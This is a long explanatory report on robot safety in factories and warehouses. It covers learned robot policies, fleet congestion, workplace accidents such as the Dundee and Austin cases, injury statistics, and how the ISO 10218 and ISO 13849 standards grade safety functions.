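The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5 from Google DeepMind, met about 12% of the criteria. It met 44% of those for adaptability and flexibility, but none for precision, real-time performance or cost and integration. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met even one criterion for safety and compliance. Although 81% of the papers contained material relevant to the criterion on reacting to hazards in real time, only one model met it.

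To check the method, an expert judged three of the papers by hand. The language model agreed with 96.6% of the expert's 447 decisions, but the expert answered yes only 31 times, so a program that always answered no would have agreed with 93%. Kube and colleagues recommend reading the scores as cautious lower bounds because the language model missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert accepted. However, it also accepted some that the expert rejected, so its total for the three papers was 32, almost the same as the expert's.

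A factory that wants to use one of the survey's 313 models will find little in that model's paper to support a safety assessment, and will have to produce most of the evidence itself. The low safety scores don't mean that the models are dangerous, since a research paper may leave out emergency stops because the robot cell handles them separately, and some of the criteria concern the surrounding equipment and documentation.

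### When an update makes something worse

A supplier may respond to new packaging by retraining the policy. The same adjustable numbers in the network usually serve all its tasks, so changing them to improve one task can make another worse. Software engineers call this a regression. They can often trace a regression in a program to an edited line, but the cause is harder to trace after retraining, which may change millions of numbers at once.

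Fei and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one of them trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together. That version scored slightly higher under unchanged conditions (97.6% against 97.1%) and higher under altered lighting (91.6% against 85.8%), but lower from a new starting pose (30.6% against 37.2%). The two versions differ in their training mix and are not successive releases of a product, but a supplier who compared only the scores under unchanged conditions after an update could miss a similar drop.

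Even within one type of change, a policy trained with a new method can complete more tasks overall but fail some that the old method's policy completed. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested policies from an old and a new training method on the same 1,506 altered tasks. With one underlying network, 71 tasks with a moved camera succeeded only under the new method and 9 only under the old. With another network, the counts were 31 and 28, so the total rose by only three although 59 tasks changed outcome. Each policy attempted each task once, so luck may explain some of these changes.

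In a warehouse that handles boxes all day and glass bottles once an hour, an update could raise the robot's average success rate while causing it to break more bottles. Comparing the old and new versions task by task can reveal this. An update can also change the arm's speed or route without changing its success rate, and a comparison of successes and failures wouldn't detect that. Safety validation may also have to be repeated after an update.

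### Congestion and deadlock in a fleet

A fleet of mobile robots can stop moving even when every robot works correctly. For example, four robots might be at the corners of a square, each waiting to move into the corner that the next one occupies. If all four follow the sensible rule of waiting until the way is clear, none of them can ever move. This is called a deadlock. Congestion is less severe because the robots delay each other but still move.

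*DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, describes models that learned from the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses. On some floors, the robots carry shelves to workers. On others, they take single packages to chutes, and sudden demand for certain chutes can cause congestion. According to the paper, interactions among hundreds of robots produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of stop-and-go traffic, which delay work unless the system anticipates them.

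The paper measures congestion as the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

(t_total − t_free) / t_total

Here t_total is the actual travel time, and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes instead of 80, the congestion delay is 20%. Amazon tested how well its models could predict the next 60 seconds of traffic. It used seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training. The best model's estimate of the congestion delay was off by 3.4% of the true value, and the worst model's was off by 187%.

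Symbotic, a warehouse-automation company, writes that sending every robot in a fleet along its shortest path is often a mistake. Researchers at MIT and Symbotic used reinforcement learning to decide which robots should go first. MIT News reports that traditional traffic methods break down as the floor gets more crowded, and that the new method is more efficient in those conditions. Symbotic funded the work, the results come from simulation, and the system is still far from use in a real warehouse.

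Learning can make congestion harder to foresee, although four simple programmed robots can also deadlock by blocking each other. If an update makes each robot slightly quicker to enter a crossing, a robot tested alone may finish its trip faster, but several hundred robots with the same update may block the crossing. Only a test or simulation of the whole floor can reveal the blockage.

### Which failures can hurt someone

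The danger from any of these failures depends mostly on where people are and what protects them. If a fence encloses the arm and opening the gate stops it, a missed grasp, a wrong item or a dropped parcel usually only damages goods or delays work. Even behind a fence, though, a heavy part can fly out of a fast-moving gripper, and a crushed lithium battery can start a fire.

When people work within reach of the arm, a drift of a few centimetres can make it touch someone's hand rather than just spoil a pick. Intertek, a testing and certification company, points out that an action suited to an object can be hazardous if the system has mistaken a person for that object. Kube and colleagues relay a warning that invalid sensor readings can make a learned system's output unpredictable. Such errors are most dangerous when only the policy's own perception protects the person, with no separate safety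 scanner.

A traffic jam among mobile robots mainly delays orders, as long as the robots' own collision protection works. But Tech Briefs reports that congestion or collisions can force a shutdown so that people can fix the problem by hand. Anyone who walks onto the floor is safe only if the robots stay still until that person leaves. If stoppages come every few minutes, staff may be tempted to bypass the gate switch that keeps the robots still.

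## What accidents in factories and warehouses show

Industrial robots have killed people since 1979. In the best-known cases, a programmed machine moved while someone was inside an area that safeguards should have kept clear or made safe. No investigator has publicly traced a serious industrial injury to a learned policy. This is only weak evidence that learned policies are safe, because few robots use them and accident reports rarely record how a robot was controlled.

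### Early deaths beside programmed robots

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system had a problem, according to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. One of the robots that usually did this job, a one-ton transfer vehicle, was still active, and its arm crushed him from behind. The plant had a tagging procedure for work near the robots, but nobody had taught it to him.

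Diario UNO's *La máquina no se detuvo* differs slightly, reporting that the robot had stopped completely before Williams climbed up and then restarted without warning. It adds that a jury blamed the lack of audible alarms and physical barriers and awarded his family $10 million. Hackaday instead refers to a settlement, which could have followed the verdict.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. The arm stood behind a fence, and unhooking the fence cut the arm's power. Hackaday reports that Urada climbed over the fence instead, so the power stayed on, and he accidentally activated the arm while it was in manual mode. His colleagues did not know that opening the fence would have stopped the arm.

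In a similar accident in the United States in 1984, a 34-year-old operator of a die-casting system crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. The rear of the robot, which he had apparently considered safe, crushed him. He had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He misjudged where the robot would be dangerous even though it was programmed and repeated its movements. A person in his position would find it even harder to judge the danger from a robot whose learned policy varies its route.

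### Ronald Adams at Dundee, 2025

Ronald Adams Sr., a machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at the Stellantis engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. The Michigan Occupational Safety and Health Administration (MIOSHA) reports in its *2025 Fatality Information* that the 63-year-old was doing maintenance near a conveyor line when a motorized arm pinned him to the conveyor and fatally crushed him. MIOSHA bases such entries on the first report of each incident, not on its investigation. The county sheriff's office told the Toledo Blade (2025) that it received the call at about 1:25 a.m.

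A lawsuit by Adams's widow, Shamenia Stewart-Adams, gives more detail. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian report from August 2026, relays the Detroit News's account of the court documents. The plant was being refitted for a new engine, and Adams was repairing a large industrial washer that cleans engine parts. A robotic arm brought parts to the washer and took them away. Two colleagues left Adams working alone while they took a break. One of them came back a few minutes later and found the arm pinning him against the conveyor. An electrician had to help raise the arm.

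The lawsuit alleges that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. It also alleges that someone had used a special key to electronically bypass a safety mechanism on the washer. The bypass would have let Adams reach the washer while the arm and other equipment around it were not in a safe mode. His family's lawyer told the Detroit News that there is no evidence Adams used the key himself. The washer's supplier, Fives Cinetic, replied in court that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. A judge has refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case, but no court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

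Workers have made further allegations through the World Socialist Web Site, a political publication that campaigns against both Stellantis and the United Auto Workers union. In *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr*, White (2026) relays testimony that managers had circulated "cheater keys", which make an open safety gate register as closed. He also reports that managers ordered workers to return the keys after Adams died, and that a tin for collecting them was half full.

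The alleged keys would have defeated the plant's lockout procedure. In a lockout, a worker disconnects a machine's power and puts a personal padlock on the switch so that nobody can restart it. A robot cell can have several power sources, and signs on the machines show where to lock each one. Workers told the publication that nobody had updated these signs after the overhead arm was moved elsewhere in the plant. If so, a repairman could have followed the signs to lock out the washer and still left the arm able to move.

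The cause of the arm's movement is unknown. Novosti reports that a worker had complained two days earlier that the system moved while in a test mode. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Fives Cinetic programmer speculated that the arm received a false signal that the washer was ready for its next part. Such a signal could make an arm running a simple programmed sequence deliver the part as designed, even with a person in the way. None of these accounts attributes the motion to machine learning.

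Some of the evidence may no longer exist. A worker told the World Socialist Web Site that the company immediately replaced the part that had crushed Adams, and White reports that the control boards holding the fault history have since restarted. MIOSHA had published no findings a year after the death, and Novosti describes the agency's investigation as still open in August 2026. An agency spokesperson told White that investigators sometimes need legal or administrative steps to obtain information. The spokesperson was describing investigations in general, but White concludes that someone refused to cooperate in this one.

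Machines other than robots can start up during a repair. White also reports that Gregory Knopf, a pipe fitter at a Ford transmission plant in Ohio, died in March 2026 when a press activated during routine maintenance. A reliable lockout would protect a repairer from either a robot or a press, because it removes the power the machine needs to carry out any command, whether a program or a neural network issued it.

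### The Tesla injury in Austin

Infobae, citing witnesses who spoke to The Information, reports that a robot that moved aluminium parts at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, pinned a software engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. The engineer was within reach because he was programming the software for the line's three robots, and someone had forgotten to switch one of them off. Another worker pressed the emergency stop. The report sent to the authorities lists a cut to the left hand, a much milder injury than the witnesses described.

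Infobae dates the injury to 2023, when it became widely known, but other press coverage dates it to 2021. When the story spread in December 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said that the injury had happened two years earlier and involved an ordinary Kuka industrial arm. His account rules out Tesla's humanoid robot but doesn't establish what software the arm was running. The known facts suggest that the robot wasn't shut down before someone entered its reach, not that a learned policy made an unusual motion.

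The same mistake could injure people who train robots, such as the person who reset the scene in the cable-clipping task. If their protection depends on someone remembering to switch the arm off before each reset, the risk of injury grows with the number of resets.

### Hazards from goods and batteries

In 2018, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, a concentrated pepper spray. Humanoid Liability, a legal-advice site, reports in *Warehouse Robot Injuries* that 24 workers went to hospital. The spray spread through the air, so it could harm workers beyond the robot's reach, and a fence around the robot would not have protected them from the fumes. Protection would have required packaging that survived the handling, a rule that kept such cans away from automated equipment, or ventilation. The site gives no cause for the puncture and doesn't describe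 how the robot was controlled.

A learned picking system could cause the same injury while moving normally. If its reward counts only completed picks, a grip that dents a can will score as well as a gentle one. The reward also won't account for whether the contents could harm someone if the package broke.

In July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. The robots there run on rails on top of a large grid of storage bins and lift groceries out. People do not normally work on the grid while the robots are moving, so the safeguards kept people away from the collision, but the fire still forced staff to leave the building. Ocado said the collision caused the fire but did not publicly explain why the robots collided. Possible explanations include a routing error, a communication fault or a worn wheel, and there is no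 public evidence that learned control was involved.

### What the American counts cover

Hackaday reports that at least 61 people died in robot-related incidents in the United States between 1992 and 2015, or about 2.5 a year. By comparison, White cites a Labor Department count of 5,070 workplace deaths from all causes in 2024. Calculating the risk per robot would also require the number of robots in use and how much time people spent near them. The victims described above were fetching parts, repairing equipment or cleaning up scrap, and none was operating a robot from outside its safeguards.

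Humanoid Liability also cites an analysis of severe-injury reports to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that found 77 robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations, head fractures and torso injuries. The 23 accidents with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

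The most common cause, in over 60% of the accidents, was "unexpected activation". This category is too broad to show whether a robot's control was learned or programmed. It covers a colleague restarting a robot without seeing the person inside, as well as a false signal of the kind suspected at Dundee. It might well also cover a learned policy that suddenly moved an arm after a pause.

The federal reports also leave out many injuries. Employers must report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital, but a cut hand like the one recorded in Austin would normally not qualify. Near misses are not included. Michigan and many other states run their own safety programmes, and their cases are generally missing from the federal severe-injury data.

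Even when a death is on record, a search for the word "robot" may miss it. None of the 46 entries on MIOSHA's list for 2025 contains the word. The entry for Adams mentions "a motorized arm". Another describes a 34-year-old senior researcher who was installing a machine at a customer's site in Holland, Michigan, when it activated and caught him between its frame and its lifting mechanism. That machine may or may not have been a robot. Anyone counting robot deaths from such descriptions has to decide what qualifies as a robot and guess at what the entries leave out.

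### Injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Robots can also affect injuries without touching anyone. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) studied injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. They found that robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones.

According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the data cover more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, though other accounts end the period in 2019. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) lists broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries.

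The proposed explanation is that robots take over some dangerous tasks but leave people with faster, less varied work. If a robot brings shelves to a worker who used to walk between them, the worker is less likely to fall but may repeat the same reach hundreds of times an hour. Burtch and colleagues therefore provide evidence about how robots change a job, and the 77% rise in non-severe injuries doesn't mean that collisions with robots rose by 77%.

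Whether total injuries rise depends on the initial ratio of severe to non-severe injuries. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 100 of each a year. Applying the two percentages gives 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, so the total rises from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if severe injuries had initially outnumbered non-severe ones by more than about 1.9 to 1. An injury rate that combines both kinds can therefore rise even though severe injuries become less common.

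An earlier analysis seems to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, examined internal records from more than 150 warehouses and found injury rates 50% higher at sites with robots. Reveal linked the higher rates to production quotas that workers could not meet safely. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and argued that the time it gives workers to recover had inflated the numbers. Amazon made this reply years before Burtch and colleagues published their journal article.

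Amazon's objection matters for any measure of severity based on time off work. If one employer sends a worker with a strained back home for a week and another assigns a worker with the same injury to light duties, the first may record a more serious case. But a generous leave policy that applied equally at every Amazon site would not by itself explain why robotic sites had higher rates.

Both analyses are observational. Amazon decided which warehouses would have robots, and those sites may also have differed in age, size, staff turnover or the goods they handled. Burtch and colleagues studied one company, so their percentages may not apply to a car plant or a small warehouse with lower quotas. They also compared warehouses with and without robots, not different ways of controlling the robots. Most of Amazon's robots in those years carried shelves to people, and the results can't show whether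 a learned picking arm is safer than a programmed one.

### What videos of humanoid robots can establish

Recent videos show humanoid robots striking people, often in public places. Infobae describes one from China in which a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, turns unexpectedly during a dance and hits a child in the face with an outstretched arm. In another, two technicians in a laboratory enter a command, and several seconds later a robot hanging from a hook starts swinging its arms at them.

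A complete, authentic video is useful evidence about safeguards. It can show that a robot moved forcefully within reach of people, whether a barrier stood between them, and how someone stopped the robot. The G1 was close enough to the front row to hit a child, so the show's organizers had not left enough distance for a wrong turn, whatever its cause.

The cause of a robot's movement is much harder to see in a video. A remote operator, a recorded routine, a faulty sensor and a learned policy could all produce the same movement. Causes can also combine. For example, engineers may script the steps of a dance and use a learned controller to keep the robot balanced. In a video from Saratov, Russia, a robot in an electronics shop throws kicks and punches after a customer pushes it. A hidden operator or a prepared routine could produce the same apparent retaliation, and one viewer dismissed it as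 pure show.

Infobae attributes most documented incidents to software or calibration faults rather than deliberate behaviour by the robot. These incidents could still have involved learning, since learned control is also software. One widely shared clip is said to show a humanoid hitting workers on its first day at a workplace. The robot's model and the cause are unknown, and some posts place the incident in Indonesia without official confirmation. Videos also can't show how often robots hit people, because the thousands of performances without such an incident aren't shared.

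### Why records could miss an injury from a learned policy

We would expect to know of no cases even if robots running on learned policies were fairly dangerous. The 77 accidents in the OSHA analysis amount to about ten a year. If, for illustration, 1% of the robots ran on learned policies and were as dangerous as the rest, they would cause about one of these accidents every ten years. If they were ten times as dangerous, they would cause about one a year, and there would still be a 37% chance of none in a given year.

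Someone would also have to recognise that the accident involved a robot that uses learning. An accident report typically describes the injury, the task and the machine, because those details help an inspector decide which safeguard was missing. An inspector who finds a bypassed gate switch can explain why a person was in danger and may have no reason to ask how the arm chose its path. The employer may not know either. A robot can combine a learned choice of target with conventional motion planning, as Amazon's Robin arms do, and a buyer may know the product only by its trade name.

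To trace an injury to a learned policy, investigators would need the commands the arm received, the images the policy based them on, and the exact version of the network in use. If a supplier has retrained the policy since the accident, testing the current version may not reproduce the motion. Investigators would also need the state of the gate switches and the signals from neighbouring machines, because an arm can move unexpectedly for reasons unrelated to its policy. Even that evidence may be gone at Dundee, although there is a conventional fault history to consult.

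## How safety standards make an industrial arm safe

International standards for industrial robot arms divide the work of protecting people between the company that makes the arm and the company that builds the cell around it. They also specify how reliably the arm must stop. The arm in the first example, which moves metal parts from a bin to a conveyor, might stand behind a fence with one gate.

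### From hazards to safeguards

The integrator, the company that builds the cell, starts with a risk assessment. The method comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all kinds of machinery. First, the integrator defines what the cell will do, how much space it needs and who will use it. It then lists the hazards, such as the arm striking someone or crushing a hand against the conveyor, or the gripper dropping a part. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

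ISO 12100 sets the order in which to reduce a risk that is too high. The integrator first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, for example by letting workers load bins from outside the fence. Safeguards such as the fence and the gate switch come next. Warnings and training deal only with the risk that remains, because they depend on people remembering them. The integrator then repeats the assessment, since a safeguard can create a new hazard, such as a narrow gap where the arm could trap someone against the fence.

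ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. The 2025 edition leaves the assessment method entirely to ISO 12100 but lengthens the list of tasks an integrator must consider, from 10 to 22. The list covers the cell's whole life, including commissioning, changes of application, software integration and disposal. The integrator must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as climbing over the fence to clear a jam. Robert Williams was fetching parts and Kenji Urada was making a repair when they died, so an assessment of normal production alone would have missed both tasks.

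The assessment also determines how reliable each safeguard has to be. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability by Performance Level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Its decision tree sets the required level based on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid injury. For example, a safeguard needs PL d if the arm could kill someone who rarely enters the cell but couldn't get out of the way. If the arm drops so many parts that someone enters every ten minutes, the safeguard needs PL e because exposure is more frequent.

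A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. PL d corresponds to SIL 2, and PL e to SIL 3.

### What the maker, the integrator and the user each do

Part 1 of the standard, ISO 10218-1, applies to the company that makes the arm. It treats the arm as partly completed machinery, because nobody can fully assess the danger without knowing the tool and the job. The maker must build in safety functions, such as stops and speed monitoring, and test the structure's strength. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She led the ISO working group on the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots.

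The maker must also give the integrator a handbook that states the grade, failure rate and response time of each safety function. The maker must measure how the arm stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of its maximum speed, load and reach, unless the arm has a safety function that limits its stopping time or distance. The integrator needs to know how far the arm travels after a stop command to decide how far away to put a safeguard.

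Part 2, ISO 10218-2, applies to the integrator. It covers the robot application, meaning the arm with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting machines. The application becomes a robot cell once the integrator has safeguarded it with a fence, light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions. Nelson Shea points out that Part 2 also applies to a factory that buys an arm and installs it itself. Because the task program is part of the application, an integrator who replaces it with a learned policy has changed something the risk assessment covers.

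The user then has to run the cell within the limits in the integrator's handbook. That includes training staff, maintaining the safeguards and locking out the power before repairs. If the user later moves the arm or changes its job, someone has to repeat the integrator's work for the new arrangement. At Dundee, workers alleged that nobody had updated the lockout signs after such a move.

According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not cover the hazards of driving an arm around on a mobile platform or a driverless truck, so warehouses that do this need other standards for those hazards. It also excludes loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal.

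### What happens when the gate opens

If a worker opens the gate while the arm is carrying a part, a safety function has to detect this, decide what to do and stop the arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls these stages detection, evaluation and reaction.

The gate switch has two separate contacts, each of which opens its own circuit when the gate moves. The safety controller reads both circuits and switches off its output if either is open. This releases two contactors, heavy-duty electrical switches that then cut power to the arm's motors. Springs then clamp the brakes onto the joints. The brakes need electricity to stay open, so a power failure also stops the arm.

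Closing the gate must not restart the arm, because a colleague might close it without noticing a person inside. The safety controller therefore keeps the arm stopped until someone presses a reset button, which the integrator puts outside the fence where the cell is clearly visible.

A contactor can fail by welding shut, which leaves the power on when it should go off. The two contactors are wired in series for redundancy, so either one can cut the power if the other has welded. But the arm still stops after the first failure, so the failure may go unnoticed for years. If the second contactor then welds too, the arm stays powered when the gate is opened.

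Diagnostics find the first failure before the second happens. Each contactor has an auxiliary contact that shows whether the contactor has opened. After every stop, the safety controller checks both contactors and keeps the arm from restarting if either hasn't opened. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that these checks detect. If a contactor fails dangerously once in a million hours on average and the coverage is 99%, one dangerous failure goes undetected every 100 million hours on average.

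Redundancy helps much less against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. An overheated cabinet could damage both contactors, or a forklift could crush a duct that carries both cables from the gate switch. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, and 10% of those failures hit both channels at once. Common causes then disable both channels once in 10 million hours. If a test after every eight-hour shift finds any failed channel, two independent failures within the same shift would be more than 10,000 times rarer. A third identical contactor in the same cabinet would therefore add little protection.

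ISO 13849-1 uses a points system to address common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both channels fail. Engineers earn points for precautions such as separating the cables, using different technologies in the two channels and protecting against overheating, and they need at least 65 out of 100. The standard also sorts architectures into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, and Category 2 adds regular tests. In Categories 3 and 4, the safety function still works after any single fault, and Category 4 has stricter requirements for detecting faults before they accumulate.

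### Three ways of stopping an arm

Cutting the power immediately is a category 0 stop in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. These stop categories are unrelated to the architecture categories above. A category 0 stop does not depend on the drives or the robot's software. However, the brakes act on each joint separately, so the arm can leave its planned path as it slows down, and repeated stops at full speed wear the brakes.

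In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off. This lets the arm stay on its path and makes a gripper less likely to drop its load. Because the drives could fail to brake, the safety controller can run a timer and cut the power when the time is up, even if the arm is still moving.

A category 2 stop also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the arm in place. This suits a cell where someone puts a new part into the gripper every minute. Because the motors could move the arm again, a separate safety function, monitored standstill, cuts the power if the joints move. This function was formerly called "safety-rated monitored stop", according to A3 (2025), the American trade association that publishes the US version of the standard.

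An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. It works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so it is a backup for the protective stop, which a safeguard such as the gate switch triggers automatically. The 2025 edition also requires a normal stop for uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the normal stop is partly meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop for routine stops.

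### From failure rates to a Performance Level

The PFH of a safety function is its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the function from working when someone needs it. Detection, evaluation and reaction all have to work for the arm to stop, so engineers add their failure rates:

PFH = PFH(detection) + PFH(evaluation) + PFH(reaction)

The table shows the dangerous failures per hour, under each standard, for an emergency stop that cuts power through two contactors. The stop is a Siemens reference design, and the figures come from Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens.

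| Stage | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Under ISO 13849-1, PL b covers dangerous failure rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ per hour, PL c from 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶, and PL d from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶. PL e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷. The Siemens total is less than a tenth of that limit, so the function reaches PL e if it also meets the requirements for architecture, diagnostics, common causes and software. Replacing the button with a gate switch would change only the detection figure.

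A rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years. That is too long to observe, so engineers calculate the rate from component data, such as how many switching cycles a contactor survives. If 10,000 such functions ran continuously for a year, about 0.6 dangerous failures would occur. Each would matter only if someone needed the stop before a check found the fault.

The two standards give very different figures for the same pair of contactors, 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ and 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, though both give the pair the highest grade. The figures depend on the calculation method as well as the hardware, so a small difference between two products may mean little.

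Because the failure rates add, one weak stage limits the whole function. If an engineer replaced the two contactors with a stop that fails dangerously at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the total would be about 5.006 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL b. A better button or controller would barely lower it.

PFH covers random hardware failures. It doesn't cover a gate switch wired to the wrong input, an error in the safety program or the use of a key to bypass the switch. The standards try to prevent wiring and programming errors with requirements for specification, review and testing. If someone bypassed a safety mechanism at Dundee, as the lawsuit alleges, even a PL e rating wouldn't have protected Ronald Adams.

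### Robot classes and the grades they require

The 2011 edition generally required the safety functions of every industrial robot to meet PL d or SIL 2. The 2025 edition of Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg object) and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need at least PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II, and its safety functions need PL d or SIL 2.

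An arm's class depends on what it can physically do, according to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), which draws on the final drafts. A large arm stays in Class II even if a safety function limits it to 250 mm/s, because that function might fail. If the arm is on a mobile base, the base's weight counts too, so most such robots will be Class II. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be Class II.

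Class II robots now have more ways to meet their requirement. The first two options are PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* and Ferraro and colleagues both describe a third, a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit equals one dangerous failure in about 258 years and is roughly in the middle of the PL d band. This option allows a single channel with regular tests (Category 2), so a maker can replace some redundancy with a stricter limit on the failure rate.

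These grades apply to the robot's own safety functions, such as its protective stop, speed monitoring and software limits. They don't cover the accuracy of the arm's movements, the quality of the task program, or the tool, which comes later. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 newtons is below the force at which pain began in any body part studied at the University of Mainz. But the Mainz tests used a flat metal surface with rounded edges, and a Class I arm holding a blade could still cut someone.

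Part 2 has default grades for the complete application. IBF Solutions lists several of them:

| Safety function | Default grade |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, for example when the gate opens | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function, which lets a person inside the cell move the arm only while holding a switch in its middle position | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

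An integrator can depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Sources differ on whether the list is binding. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, but Hartmann and colleagues and the component maker IDEC call it normative, which would make it a binding part of the standard.

The two sets of grades can conflict. If an integrator puts a Class I robot with a PL b stop into a cell that needs a PL d protective stop, the whole function reaches only PL b. Ferraro and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety function outside the robot's controller. For example, the integrator could install monitored contactors that cut the robot's supply. Upgrading the robot may be impossible, since a Category B design can't exceed PL b and a Category 1 can't exceed PL c. A robot that was cheaper because of its lower grade may therefore need extra hardware.

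### Software limits, cybersecurity and collaborative applications

An arm can usually reach further than its job requires. The 2025 edition makes software limits on its reach full safety functions, graded like any other. The safety-rated part of the robot's controller calculates the arm's position from the measured joint angles and stops the arm if it crosses a boundary. A dynamic limit can change while the robot is working, for example to keep the arm on the left side of the cell while someone loads the right side.

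If an integrator replaces the task program with a learned policy, a monitored boundary can keep the arm away from a fence that the old program never approached. The arm travels some distance after the controller triggers a stop, so the boundary has to leave room for that distance. The calculation of safe distances includes it.

A software limit works only if its settings are correct, so the new edition requires a way to verify them, such as a checksum, a short number that the controller calculates from all the safety settings. The integrator can record this number after testing the cell, and an inspector can later compare it with the current one. If someone has raised a speed limit or moved a boundary, the numbers will differ. The checksum covers only the safety settings, so replacing a neural network that controls the task wouldn't change it.

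Both parts of the standard now cover cybersecurity. Makers and integrators have to assess whether someone could interfere with the robot through a network. If an attack could endanger people, Part 1 requires protections such as user authentication and encrypted communication. Hartmann and colleagues explain that an intruder can cause dangerous movements by reprogramming a robot or switching off a safety function. A cell that receives retrained policies over a network has an additional connection to protect.

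The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", meaning one designed so that people and a moving robot may share space. An arm whose empty, rounded gripper is harmless on contact could cut someone when it carries sheet metal, so whether people may work beside it depends on what it carries as well as on the arm itself. Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for such applications, including limits on contact force and pressure.

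Ferraro and colleagues note that any industrial robot could now, in principle, be part of a collaborative application. The maker can provide functions for guiding the arm by hand, slowing or stopping it as a person approaches, and limiting contact forces. The integrator must then show that the complete application is safe with its real tool and workpieces.

### Validating the finished cell

Before handing over the cell, the integrator has to verify that its design meets the requirements and validate that the installed cell protects people as intended. Part 2 has a table of suitable methods for each requirement, such as inspection, measurement or a practical test. The table was binding in 2011 and is now guidance, but the integrator must still verify and validate the cell.

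In the bin-picking cell, the integrator might open the gate while the arm carries its heaviest part at full speed and measure how long the arm takes to stop. The integrator might also disconnect one contact of the gate switch to check that the safety controller detects the fault and blocks a restart, and would drive the arm towards its software limits from several directions. If people share the arm's space and contact is allowed, the integrator also has to measure the contact forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect these measurements and the extra documentation to raise engineering costs even for simple applications.

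Opening the gate while the arm runs at full speed and load gives useful evidence about whether the arm will stop under any task program that keeps to the same speed and load. Watching the arm complete 500 normal picks gives much less evidence about this, because nobody opens the gate.

### Where the 2025 edition applies

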